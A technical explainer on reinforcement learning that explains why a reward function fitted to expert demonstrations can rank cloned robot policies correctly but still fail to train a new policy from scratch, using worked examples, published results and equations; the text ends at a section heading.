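# Why a reward learned from expert data can rank policies correctly and still fail to train one

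## Rewards learned from expert data and the two jobs they are given

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A reward function scores each thing the program does, and the program changes its behaviour to raise its total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand (how many points should a robot lose for tearing a napkin while folding it?). Researchers therefore often fit one to expert data, meaning recordings of a skilled person or program at work. This learned reward stands in for the true reward, the measure of success that people care about.

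A reward learned from expert data can rank existing policies correctly and still fail to train a good new one. In a hypothetical example, three robot controllers trained to copy an expert might succeed in 20, 50 and 90 percent of their attempts, and a learned reward might rank them correctly. A new controller that starts from random behaviour and trains on the same reward might then reach only 30 percent. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found this kind of training failure in *EvIL*, where rewards from standard methods consistently failed to train a good new agent, even in the environment that the expert data came from.

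### Policies, returns and advantages

At each time step an agent finds itself in a state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action $a$. Its policy $\pi$ sets the probability of each action in each state. One run of $T$ steps is an episode, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, on average:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

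The second argument matters a good deal here, because one policy has one return under the true reward and another under the learned one.

A return measures a whole policy, but to improve a policy, a learner needs to evaluate individual actions. It usually does this with the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

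Many reinforcement learning algorithms build on the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ raises the return fastest. In a form that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present, it is

$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\pi_{\theta}, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta}}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi_{\theta}}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

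In practice, the learner runs its current policy, estimates which actions did better than average, makes those slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely, and repeats. The expectation is over episodes of the current policy, so the reward affects learning only in states that policy visits. The advantage also depends on the current policy. Swinging a leg far forward may help a robot that can catch its balance afterwards but make a less trained one fall, so the same action in the same state can have a negative advantage early in training and a positive one later.

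### Copying the expert directly

Expert data can also train a policy without a reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action from the state, which produces a cloned policy.

The known weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the clone in a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse, so it drifts further. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a per-step error $\epsilon$ and an episode of $T$ steps, the worst-case shortfall in return grows as $\epsilon T^2$ for methods that, like cloning, work offline from the expert's states, but only as $\epsilon T$ for methods that compare rewards along the learner's own episodes. The offline bound is quadratic because there are $T$ chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to $T$ remaining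 steps, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss.

These are worst cases, and clones often do much better. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained clones on expert datasets of several sizes and measured them on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The clones excelled on Reacher, a simulated arm, and were satisfactory on four simulated locomotion tasks when given enough data. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, they never got past 60 percent of expert performance. A clone's quality often depends on how much data it was trained on, so cloning is a handy way to produce policies of varying quality.

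### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way round and looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The bare problem has too many solutions. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes the expert optimal, along with every other policy. Some further criterion has to pick among the candidates, and a common one takes the form of a two-player game:

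$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{f}\; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $\pi$ is the learner's, and $f$ is a candidate reward. One player picks $f$ to maximise the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's, and the other picks $\pi$ to close it. Suppose a learner drives at the expert's speed but cuts corners. The reward with the largest gap then penalises cutting corners. Once the learner stops cutting corners, that reward no longer separates it from the expert, and the reward player picks a new one that targets a remaining difference.

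If the true reward is among the candidates in this game, the learner's shortfall under the true reward is at most the largest gap over all candidates. If that largest gap is close to zero, the learner must perform about as well as the expert, even though the true reward is still unknown. But this guarantee covers only the policy. The $f$ in use when the game ends may not resemble the true reward, and a second learner may not be able to use it.

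How the two players take turns matters for that second learner. Classical algorithms solve the full reinforcement learning problem from scratch for each candidate reward. This requires a great deal of interaction with the environment, but Sapora and colleagues argue that it gives some reason to expect the final reward to train new policies, since the procedure included full training on each reward. Newer algorithms alternate between small updates to the reward and the policy, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

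Cloning and reward learning are more closely related than this contrast suggests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a version of the game that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. This version underlies both a leading classical method and the best-known newer one. The paper proves that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, a standard form of cloning, is equivalent to playing this game with rewards restricted to a constant times the logarithms of the policies' own action probabilities.

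### Adversarial imitation, step by step

The best-known newer method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced. The part of the reward player falls to a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
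2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that its output rises on the expert's recordings and falls on the learner's.
3. Convert its output into a reward, $r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$.
4. Take one policy-gradient step on this reward, with a limit on how far the policy may move, and go back to the first step.

The original paper lets $D$ stand for the probability that the behaviour is *not* the expert's and minimises a cost of $\log D$. The formula above is equivalent, but uses the notation of *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). An action that the discriminator rates 90 percent likely to be the expert's gets a reward of about 2.3, and one it rates 10 percent likely gets about 0.1. When the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, its best output is one half everywhere, so every action gets the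 same reward of 0.69.

This works well for producing a policy. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. It mostly beat cloning on the eight other than Reacher, and on the humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. But the reward it produces may not be worth keeping. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function". It gives a direction from the learner's current behaviour towards the expert's, and each round refits it to the learner's changed behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which builds on GAIL, warns that the rewards it learns may not correspond to a true reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning for the same reason.

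### Ranking policies and training them

People who have a learned reward $f$ in hand put it to two uses, and the uses ask for different things.

To rank two finished policies, we compute $J(\pi_1, f)$ and $J(\pi_2, f)$ and keep the policy with the higher total. Only the order of the totals matters, so it makes no difference whether the reward arrives all at once in the last step or at odd places along the way. Some applications need only ranking. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains language models in a game against a critic that compares their answers with an expert's, describes an earlier example by Sun and van der Schaar. Their system used a classifier learned from expert demonstrations to score a batch of candidate answers, then returned the highest-scoring one.

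Training passes through a series of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and the first may be close to random. At each policy, the small change that raises the learned return should also raise the true return. The change in learned return must also be large enough for the learner to detect in a limited number of episodes. An error in $f$ at $\pi_3$ can make training fail even if $f$ is faultless from $\pi_{50}$ onwards, because the learner may never reach $\pi_{50}$. This can happen even in a task with only two steps.

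Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list a usable training signal and the ability to rank sampled answers as separate requirements, and test them separately. They train language models on worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 percent when the reward depended on a judgement at the end of the solution, and 38.4 percent when every word fragment received its own judgement. Supervised imitation of the same solutions gave 70.1 percent. These results are only indirect evidence that a reward can rank policies correctly and still fail to train one, because each reward kept changing alongside its policy and the scores do not show how well the 38.4 percent reward ranked answers.

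Suppose a robot's reward is 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. If it is accurate, this reward ranks policies exactly by success rate. But *RoboReward* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robot behaviour from images and text, found that policies learned faster from rewards for partial progress than from rewards for success alone. These experiments fine-tuned an existing policy. A policy that started from scratch and never succeeded would get no signal from a success reward.

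However, *RoboReward* also reports that reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes tended to give better reinforcement learning, and the correlation was strong. The two jobs are therefore related, and a reward that scores behaviour accurately is more likely to train a policy well. But the study measured the size of the errors in the scores, which is a stricter standard than whether the scores put behaviour in the right order.

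### The usual check against cloned policies

Researchers who have fitted a reward want to know whether it works before spending robot time on it. The easiest way to judge it is by the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) caution in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can hide a reward's inability to train new policies from scratch, though their rewards were learned from preferences between behaviours, not from demonstrations. A more independent check uses cloned policies.

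Testing whether a reward ranks policies correctly begins with a set of cloned policies of different quality, made by varying the amount of data or the length of training. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) varied both for a robot arm that moves chess pieces, though its purpose was to study cloning, not to test a reward. It drew nested training sets of 100, 316, 1,000, about 3,200 and 10,000 successful expert episodes, and saved versions of the policy, known as checkpoints, after between 1,000 and 165,000 updates. Longer training did not reliably produce a better clone. The success rate rose and fell between checkpoints, and the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on held-out data never succeeded. Each clone's success rate therefore has to be measured separately. In the chess study, a trial counted as a success only if the king ended upright with its centre inside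 the target square and the arm back at rest.

Next, each clone runs for several episodes while the learned reward scores every step. The clone's learned return is its total score per episode, averaged over episodes. The last step compares the order of the learned returns with the order of the true ones, usually through a rank correlation or a count of the pairs ordered the same way. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the count. It takes every pair of episodes that human judges scored differently and measures how often the reward model ranks the two episodes in the same order as the judges. Perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. Three recent reward models for robots scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools. Only one of the three was trained mainly on expert demonstrations, and the episodes came from a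 mixed collection of existing policies, not from a graded series of clones.

Studies differ more in which behaviour they score than in the arithmetic they use. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), whose method learns from feedback on behaviour rather than from an expert, plots learned return against true return for episodes a learner encountered during training. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between the two was 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 for three simulated bodies. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) still uses clones, but it rates 700 intermediate checkpoints by their prediction error instead of a learned reward.

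The check against clones is popular because it takes little compute. Training a new policy on the reward requires a full run of reinforcement learning, often several, while scoring a clone takes a modest batch of episodes and no further learning. The drawback is that every policy in the comparison learned its behaviour from the expert's recordings.

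## What agreement with cloned policies shows and what it leaves open

Suppose a learned reward $f$ ranks five cloned policies in the same order as the true reward $r$, and let $\Pi$ be the set of tested policies. Saying that $f$ and $r$ agree could mean at least four things.

- Average returns agree if, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$, $J(\pi, f) > J(\pi', f)$ exactly when $J(\pi, r) > J(\pi', r)$.
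- Single episodes agree if the same holds for the total scores of any two episodes.
- All policies agree if average returns still agree when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy.
- The best policies agree if the policy with the highest possible return under $f$ also has the highest possible return under $r$.

The check against clones tests only the clones' average returns. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines equivalence and hackability only relative to a specified set of policies. Two rewards are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies in the same order. They are hackable on that set if they rank at least one pair of its policies in opposite orders.

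### Three clones and a policy that nobody tested

Agreement between averages implies little, as a made-up example shows. In it, a robot has to put a full cup on a table, and every episode ends in one of four ways.

| How the episode ends | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup on the table | 10 | 8 |
| Half-spilled cup on the table | 4 | 1 |
| Cup dropped on the floor | 0 | 2 |
| Cup held above the table until time runs out | 0 | 9 |

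A learned reward could easily produce the odd-looking 9 in the last row. Every recording shows the expert holding the cup above the table just before letting go. If the reward gives points for each step that resembles that moment, a robot that never lets go gets the highest total. Training the reward and the learner against each other would correct this only if the learner happened to try holding on to the cup.

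Now take three clones of increasing quality and one policy from outside the test.

| Policy | Full | Spilled | Dropped | Held | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Clone B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Clone C | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Untested policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 9.0 |

The learned reward ranks the clones perfectly, but it misranks some single episodes because it gives a dropped cup more reward than a spilled one. This error doesn't change the order of the clones' average scores, since full cups account for most of every clone's score. The untested policy has the highest learned return and the lowest true return, so the two rewards disagree on which policy is best and on the ranking when all policies are included.

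Skalse and colleagues write a policy's return as a sum over states and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that state and action. Each correctly ordered pair of policies therefore gives one linear inequality on the reward. Clone B beats clone A as long as $f(\text{full}) > f(\text{dropped})$. Clone C beats clone B as long as $f(\text{full})$ exceeds the average of $f(\text{spilled})$ and $f(\text{dropped})$. A perfect ranking of the three clones establishes only these two inequalities. Neither includes the score for holding the cup, since no clone held it to the end. Ten more clones would add inequalities, but none would include that score unless one of those clones held the cup to the end.

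Even a learned reward that orders every episode correctly can rank policies wrongly. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10, which put them in the same order. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has a true return of 4 and a learned return of 9. A policy that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise averages 5 under both rewards. The learned reward therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true return.

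### From a few policies to all of them

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a second reward that never reverses the true order yet is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If the set instead includes every small variation on some randomised policy, any learned reward that does not rank all the policies equally either gives exactly the true order or reverses at least one pair.

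In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point when clean. The learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. A robot that follows a fixed plan can clean any of eight sets of rooms, and the learned reward never reverses the order of any two. Reversals become possible when the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a true return of 1 and a learned return of 0. Another cleans only the attic in half of its episodes and nothing in the other half, so it gets 0.5 under both rewards. The learned reward ranks the second policy higher, even though the first has the higher true return. A policy-gradient learner uses randomised policies throughout training, so it is exposed to this kind of error.

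*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a version in terms of gradients, which is closer to what a learner does. If a small change to some policy raises the learned return and lowers the true one, then the two returns rank some pair of nearby policies in opposite order. The returns can rank all policies in a region the same way only if no small change within that region raises one return and lowers the other. Ranking five cloned policies compares the returns at five points and doesn't measure the gradient at any of them.

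This standard is severe, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definitions are conservative, since a reversed pair does no harm if training never goes near it. But they still suggest using rewards from inverse reinforcement learning as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimise. The theorems show that a reward which ranks clones well is not guaranteed to succeed in training, though they do not show that it will fail.

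### What expert data leaves undecided

The recordings that the reward was meant to explain cannot completely fill the gap. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so a shortage of recordings is not the cause.

A test against clones does at least eliminate the reward of zero everywhere, because that reward gives all the clones the same score. Other wrong answers survive the test. The most important family comes from potential-based shaping, which replaces a reward $r$ with

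$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change sure to do so when how the environment works is unknown.

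Suppose a corridor has three squares followed by a goal worth 10 points, and rewards are not discounted. Without shaping, a robot that walks straight from the first square to the goal earns 0, 0 and 10 for its three moves. If the potential is 0, 1 and 2 on the three squares and 0 at the goal, the moves earn 1, 1 and 8 instead. If the sign of the potential is flipped, they earn −1, −1 and 12. The total is 10 in all three cases because each square's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. A detour doesn't change the total either, since stepping back undoes the shaping points from stepping forward.

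In this corridor, all three rewards give identical returns to every policy that always reaches the goal, so ranking such clones cannot reveal which reward was used. The cancellation is exact if every episode ends at the same potential, or if episodes never end and returns are discounted. A robot that ran out of time on the third square would keep 2 points under one version and lose 2 under the other. During training, one version adds points for every step a beginner takes towards the goal, while another subtracts points. With perfect estimates of the advantage this would make no difference, because shaping lowers $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ and $V^{\pi}(s)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. But real learners estimate advantages from a limited number of episodes, often looking only a few steps ahead, so the difference can matter a lot.

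Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why demonstrations can't distinguish these versions. The expert behaves optimally under all of them, so the demonstrations fit each equally well. A reward that depends on the state and action also has the potential of the original next state built into it. If the environment changes so that the same action leads to a different state, the extra terms no longer cancel, and the best policy may change. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a reward that depends on the state alone, with a separate term to absorb the shaping.

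*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that an even less informative reward, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, explains an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This reward is higher for actions the expert is more likely to take, and it contains no separate description of the goal. Fu and colleagues report several cases in which a reward of this kind only encouraged mimicry and failed to produce the desired behaviour after the environment changed.

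Such a reward could rank clones very well. A clone trained on more data usually acts more like the expert and usually succeeds more often. Its learned and true returns then rise together because both depend on how closely it copies the expert, so similarity to the expert is hard to distinguish from success at the task. A policy that succeeds without acting like the expert, or one that acts like the expert but fails, would distinguish the two, but cloning is rarely meant to produce either.

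Extra information narrows the choice of reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) penalises rewards that make unrecorded actions look optimal, to address cases like the hovering robot. From the rewards that remain, it picks the one with the widest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be much worse, such as one that acts at random. Adding random behaviour is useful because it is so unlike a clone's. But many policies lie between random and expert, and a comparison with one bad policy gives little information about how to rank them.

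### Fitting the demonstrations and capturing the task

Zhou and Li argue in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the field has focused on the wrong kind of fit. A reward can closely match the demonstrations, which they call data alignment, and still misrepresent the task. They define a task by an order over policies and a set of acceptable ones. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns a higher return than every unacceptable one. If clone C is acceptable in the cup example, the learned reward is not task-aligned, because the hovering policy earns 9.0 and clone C earns 7.3.

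Their definition of task alignment requires only that the reward separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The order within each group does not matter. This relaxation is sensible, but it does not give a learner much help. A learner starting from scratch begins with an unacceptable policy, and a task-aligned reward can still scramble the order of all the unacceptable policies.

Their remedy, called PAGAR, doesn't try to find the one correct reward. It keeps a set $R$ of candidates that explain the demonstrations about equally well and looks for a policy that does respectably under all of them:

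$$\min_{\pi_P}\; \max_{f \in R}\; \Big[\max_{\pi_A} J(\pi_A, f) - J(\pi_P, f)\Big]$$

The bracket is the regret, or how far $\pi_P$ falls short of the best policy for the reward $f$. In practice, the algorithm trains two policies on the current reward. $\pi_A$ stands in for the best policy, while $\pi_P$ is the one to keep and also learns from $\pi_A$'s episodes. The algorithm then changes the reward to widen the gap between the two, with a penalty if the new reward fits the demonstrations too poorly, and repeats.

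Suppose the candidates are the learned reward from the cup example and a second reward that differs only in giving 0 for holding the cup. Hovering has a regret of 0 under the first reward and 8 under the second. Always placing a full cup has a regret of 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Of these two policies, placing the cup has the lower worst-case regret, even though nobody has worked out which reward is right.

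Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable under two conditions. The candidate set must contain task-aligned rewards whose high scores closely follow the task's order, and some policy must behave enough like the expert to have low regret across the whole set. They expect this to hold more easily for tasks that simply succeed or fail. The user chooses, by trial and error, how well a reward must explain the demonstrations to enter the set.

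In small mazes where the agent sees only the area in front of it, PAGAR reached high returns from ten demonstrations with less training than GAIL, and one version still learned well from a single demonstration. It also beat GAIL and two other imitation methods when the demonstrations came from one maze and the learner trained in a different one. Gains on simulated robots were smaller. Adding PAGAR to an existing method that learns from fixed datasets raised the score from 80.8 to 92.9 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and from 106.9 to 111.2 on Hopper, but left the Walker2d score unchanged at 108.4.

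These results support the claim that a single reward fitted to demonstrations is fragile. They don't provide a more robust reward to reuse, because PAGAR produces a policy trained against rewards that changed throughout training.

### How steady the clones are

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, give a reason to doubt that the clones' true returns are a fixed standard, which is how this report has treated them so far. They cloned expert policies for simulated walking robots under conditions chosen to make cloning easy: 900 training episodes of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert, and a network large enough to represent it exactly. For part of one run on the two-legged Walker2d, they measured the clone's return after every training update, from the same 20 starting positions each time.

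Between nearby updates, the return could change by more than half of the maximum reward, while the cloning loss, the error in predicting the expert's actions, varied by less than 1 percent of its range. Small differences in action compound over a thousand steps of walking, so one version of the policy can keep its balance while a nearby version falls. More data did not stop these swings, even when every training step used fresh episodes. The swings were much smaller for two other robots, Ant and Humanoid, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

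In a ranking test, "the clone trained on 300 episodes" is therefore one checkpoint from a run that contains both good and bad ones, and which one was saved is partly luck. Other imitation methods have a similar problem. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), a learner that combines cloning with reinforcement learning averaged 802 points at its best checkpoint and 218 at its last. A researcher who picked the other checkpoint could get a different true ranking of the policies and so reach a different conclusion about the reward.

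Averaging the returns of several checkpoints from each run gives a steadier ranking, but it discards the comparisons that most resemble training. Suppose three runs average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the checkpoints within each run vary by 0.3 either side of the average. A learned reward could rank the three averages perfectly while giving every checkpoint in a run the same score. It would then fail to distinguish a checkpoint that walks from a neighbouring one that falls, even though a learner improves by small steps between such neighbours.

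*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) found a similar gap in a humanoid robot that balances on one leg. The training reward levelled off and was essentially uncorrelated with success in the test simulator, while success varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, not cloning, so this is only a parallel case.

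Averaging over episodes can also hide differences between policies. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tested a clone of human pilots landing a simulated craft. The same weights averaged +185.6 when the policy sampled actions from its predicted probabilities and −190.2 when it always took the most likely action. The pilots fired the main engine in short bursts, on 42 percent of steps, and always taking the most likely action presumably replaces many of those bursts with no thrust. With sampled actions, the clone matched a planning method on average, so comparing only means would not separate the two, but the clone's worst landing scored −190.8, while the planner's worst was −70.9 or better.

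Block and colleagues found that averaging the network's weights, rather than the scores, is an effective fix. An exponential moving average of the weights over recent updates gives a policy that can be run, and it reduced the swings in every set-up they tried. For one of their larger networks, the spread of returns in the middle half of training fell from 0.65 to 0.10, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Policies made this way are still clones, but they are a better standard for comparison.

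### When a ranking is enough

None of this matters much to someone who only has to choose among finished policies. Training a robot by cloning produces a dozen or more checkpoints, and someone has to decide which to install. These candidates already exist, and none of them will change in response to its score. A hovering robot that scores 9 does no harm if it isn't one of them.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, built a score for exactly this purpose. It needs no trial runs, only a set of successful recordings kept out of training, and it works in four steps:

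1. At each moment of a recording, compare the actions that the policy predicts with the recorded ones.
2. Look up how much the recorded actions themselves vary in similar situations. A deviation within that range gets full marks, and a larger one gets less.
3. Multiply the marks together as the recording goes on, so that an early blunder reduces the credit for everything after it.
4. Average the running product over time and over all the recordings.

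The usual alternative, average prediction error on held-out data, treats every deviation alike. Kim and colleagues showed why this is a weakness by adding noise to one policy in two ways. Mild noise throughout lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while strong noise only at critical moments, such as lining up a lid with its box, lowered it by 40. Prediction error changed by about 2.5 percent in both cases, but the RACE score fell by 1.4 percent with the mild noise and 52.7 percent with the strong noise.

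They then ranked 12 checkpoints from each of 80 training runs, across eight simulated two-armed tasks, and compared the rankings with success rates from 200 trials per checkpoint. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for RACE and 0.52 for the loss on held-out demonstrations. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in only 44 percent of runs but placed it in the top five in 95 percent, so it is more useful for shortlisting checkpoints than for picking the best one. In 1,800 trials on a real arm, RACE's ranking also followed success rates, while the held-out loss nearly reversed the true order for one of the two types of policy.

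The 0.83 correlation depends partly on settings tuned for each task. Averaged over three kinds of reference recording, the correlation was 0.80 with tuned settings and 0.69 with one shared setting. RACE also uses a policy's predictions only in recorded situations, so it doesn't measure whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes. Because RACE only ranks policies, the top-ranked checkpoint may still be bad, and Kim and colleagues advise testing the chosen policy on the robot before relying on it.

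## Training a new policy on a frozen reward

Relearning is the most direct test of whether a learned reward can train a policy, and not just rank finished ones. It means freezing the reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring that policy's true return. The new policy can do much worse than the one that trained alongside the reward.

McKinney and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only needs a policy for the original environment and can keep the first learner and discard the reward. But they argue that such a method learns a policy rather than a reward, and uses the changing reward only as a helpful bias during training. People often want to use a reward for other things, such as training a policy with a stronger algorithm or a different network.

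### A reward that fits one learner's history

A changing reward can train a policy well without ever being right everywhere at once. Suppose GAIL trains a robot to walk. Early in the run the robot mostly lies on the floor, so the discriminator learns to tell lying from the expert's walking. Later the robot stands still, and the discriminator learns to tell standing from walking. The rewards per step might look like this:

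| Behaviour | Early reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Standing still | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Walking like the expert | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The first learner gets the early reward while it is still on the floor, and gains 0.8 points per step by standing up. By the time the late reward arrives, it is already standing and gains 2.2 points by walking. The discriminator is no longer trained on examples of lying, but its weights keep changing, and this shifts its output for lying. In this example, that output is now one half, which converts to a reward of 0.7. A new policy that trains on the late reward starts on the floor and loses 0.6 points per step if it stands up.

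The late reward would still pass a test against clones. Clones of a walking expert walk most of the time and lie on the floor after a fall. A clone that walks for 90 percent of an episode averages 2.1 points per step, and one that walks for half of it averages 1.5, so the reward ranks them correctly. Neither clone stands still, so the test never checks the score for standing still, which the new policy has to pass through.

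### Full solutions and small steps

Classical methods solve the learner's whole problem again for each new reward, so their policies carry no history of this kind. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the loop for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, where a feature might be the distance covered in a step. Each round begins with soft value iteration, which works out the long-run value of every state, including a bonus for randomness, and so gives the best policy $\pi_\theta$ for the current weights. The round then compares the feature totals of the expert and of that policy, and updates the weights with a step size $\alpha$:

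$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right)$$

If the expert covers 10 metres per episode, the weight on distance goes up when the policy covers 4 and down when it covers 14.

A full solution can expose errors far from anything the expert does. If lying on the floor had the highest score, the next policy would lie on the floor, and the next update would lower that score. But the loop corrects only errors large enough for the best policy to exploit. In the walking example, lying scores 0.7 and walking scores 2.3, so the full solution walks and the loop doesn't correct the 0.7. Soft value iteration computes the best policy from a model of the environment, so it never has to learn by trial and error how to get up off the floor. The guarantee is stronger when the inner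 solver is itself a reinforcement learner that starts from scratch each round, because each round then includes something close to a relearning test.

Sapora and colleagues point to successful uses of classical methods in robotics, computer vision and human-computer interaction as evidence that the rewards these methods learn can train new policies. But going back to full solutions, instead of GAIL's small alternating steps, might take an infeasible amount of interaction on the larger problems that people now want to solve.

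### When a better first learner leaves a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues showed how far the two learners can diverge, though with rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. A program compared pairs of short clips from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, and preferred the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

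where $R(\sigma)$ is the clip's total true reward. A clip that is 1 point better therefore wins 73 percent of the time. Each run went through 50 rounds of collecting clips, comparing them, refitting the reward and training the first learner a little further. It used 2,000 comparisons in all.

McKinney and colleagues varied the first learner's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new learners on each reward. With larger budgets, the first learner performed better but the new learners performed worse. Judging these rewards by the first learner's performance would therefore have favored the ones that were worst for retraining.

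McKinney and colleagues attribute this to coverage, meaning how much of the range from bad to good behaviour the comparisons include. A budget of 1 million steps gives the first learner 20,000 steps of training per round, and a budget of 8 million gives it 160,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner needs 800,000 steps to run well. About 40 of the 50 rounds would collect clips of weak running with the small budget, but only about 5 would with the large one. The large budget would therefore give the reward model very little data on the transition from bad running to good. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a policy that starts at random.

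The clips they collected fit this account. In an example run with the largest budget, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a run with the smallest budget were spread more evenly. But the experiment changed the mix of clips only indirectly, through the budget, so it doesn't prove that coverage was the cause. The effect also did not appear in a much simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. There, training the first learner for longer did not noticeably hurt newcomers, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a first learner in such a small grid either finds the best policy every round or explores so little that reward learning fails, so a gradual decline is unlikely to appear.

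If coverage is the cause, expert demonstrations should have the same problem, since they consist of good behaviour by design. In a method like GAIL, the only weak behaviour comes from the learner, mostly early in the run.

### Spurious high rewards in unvisited states

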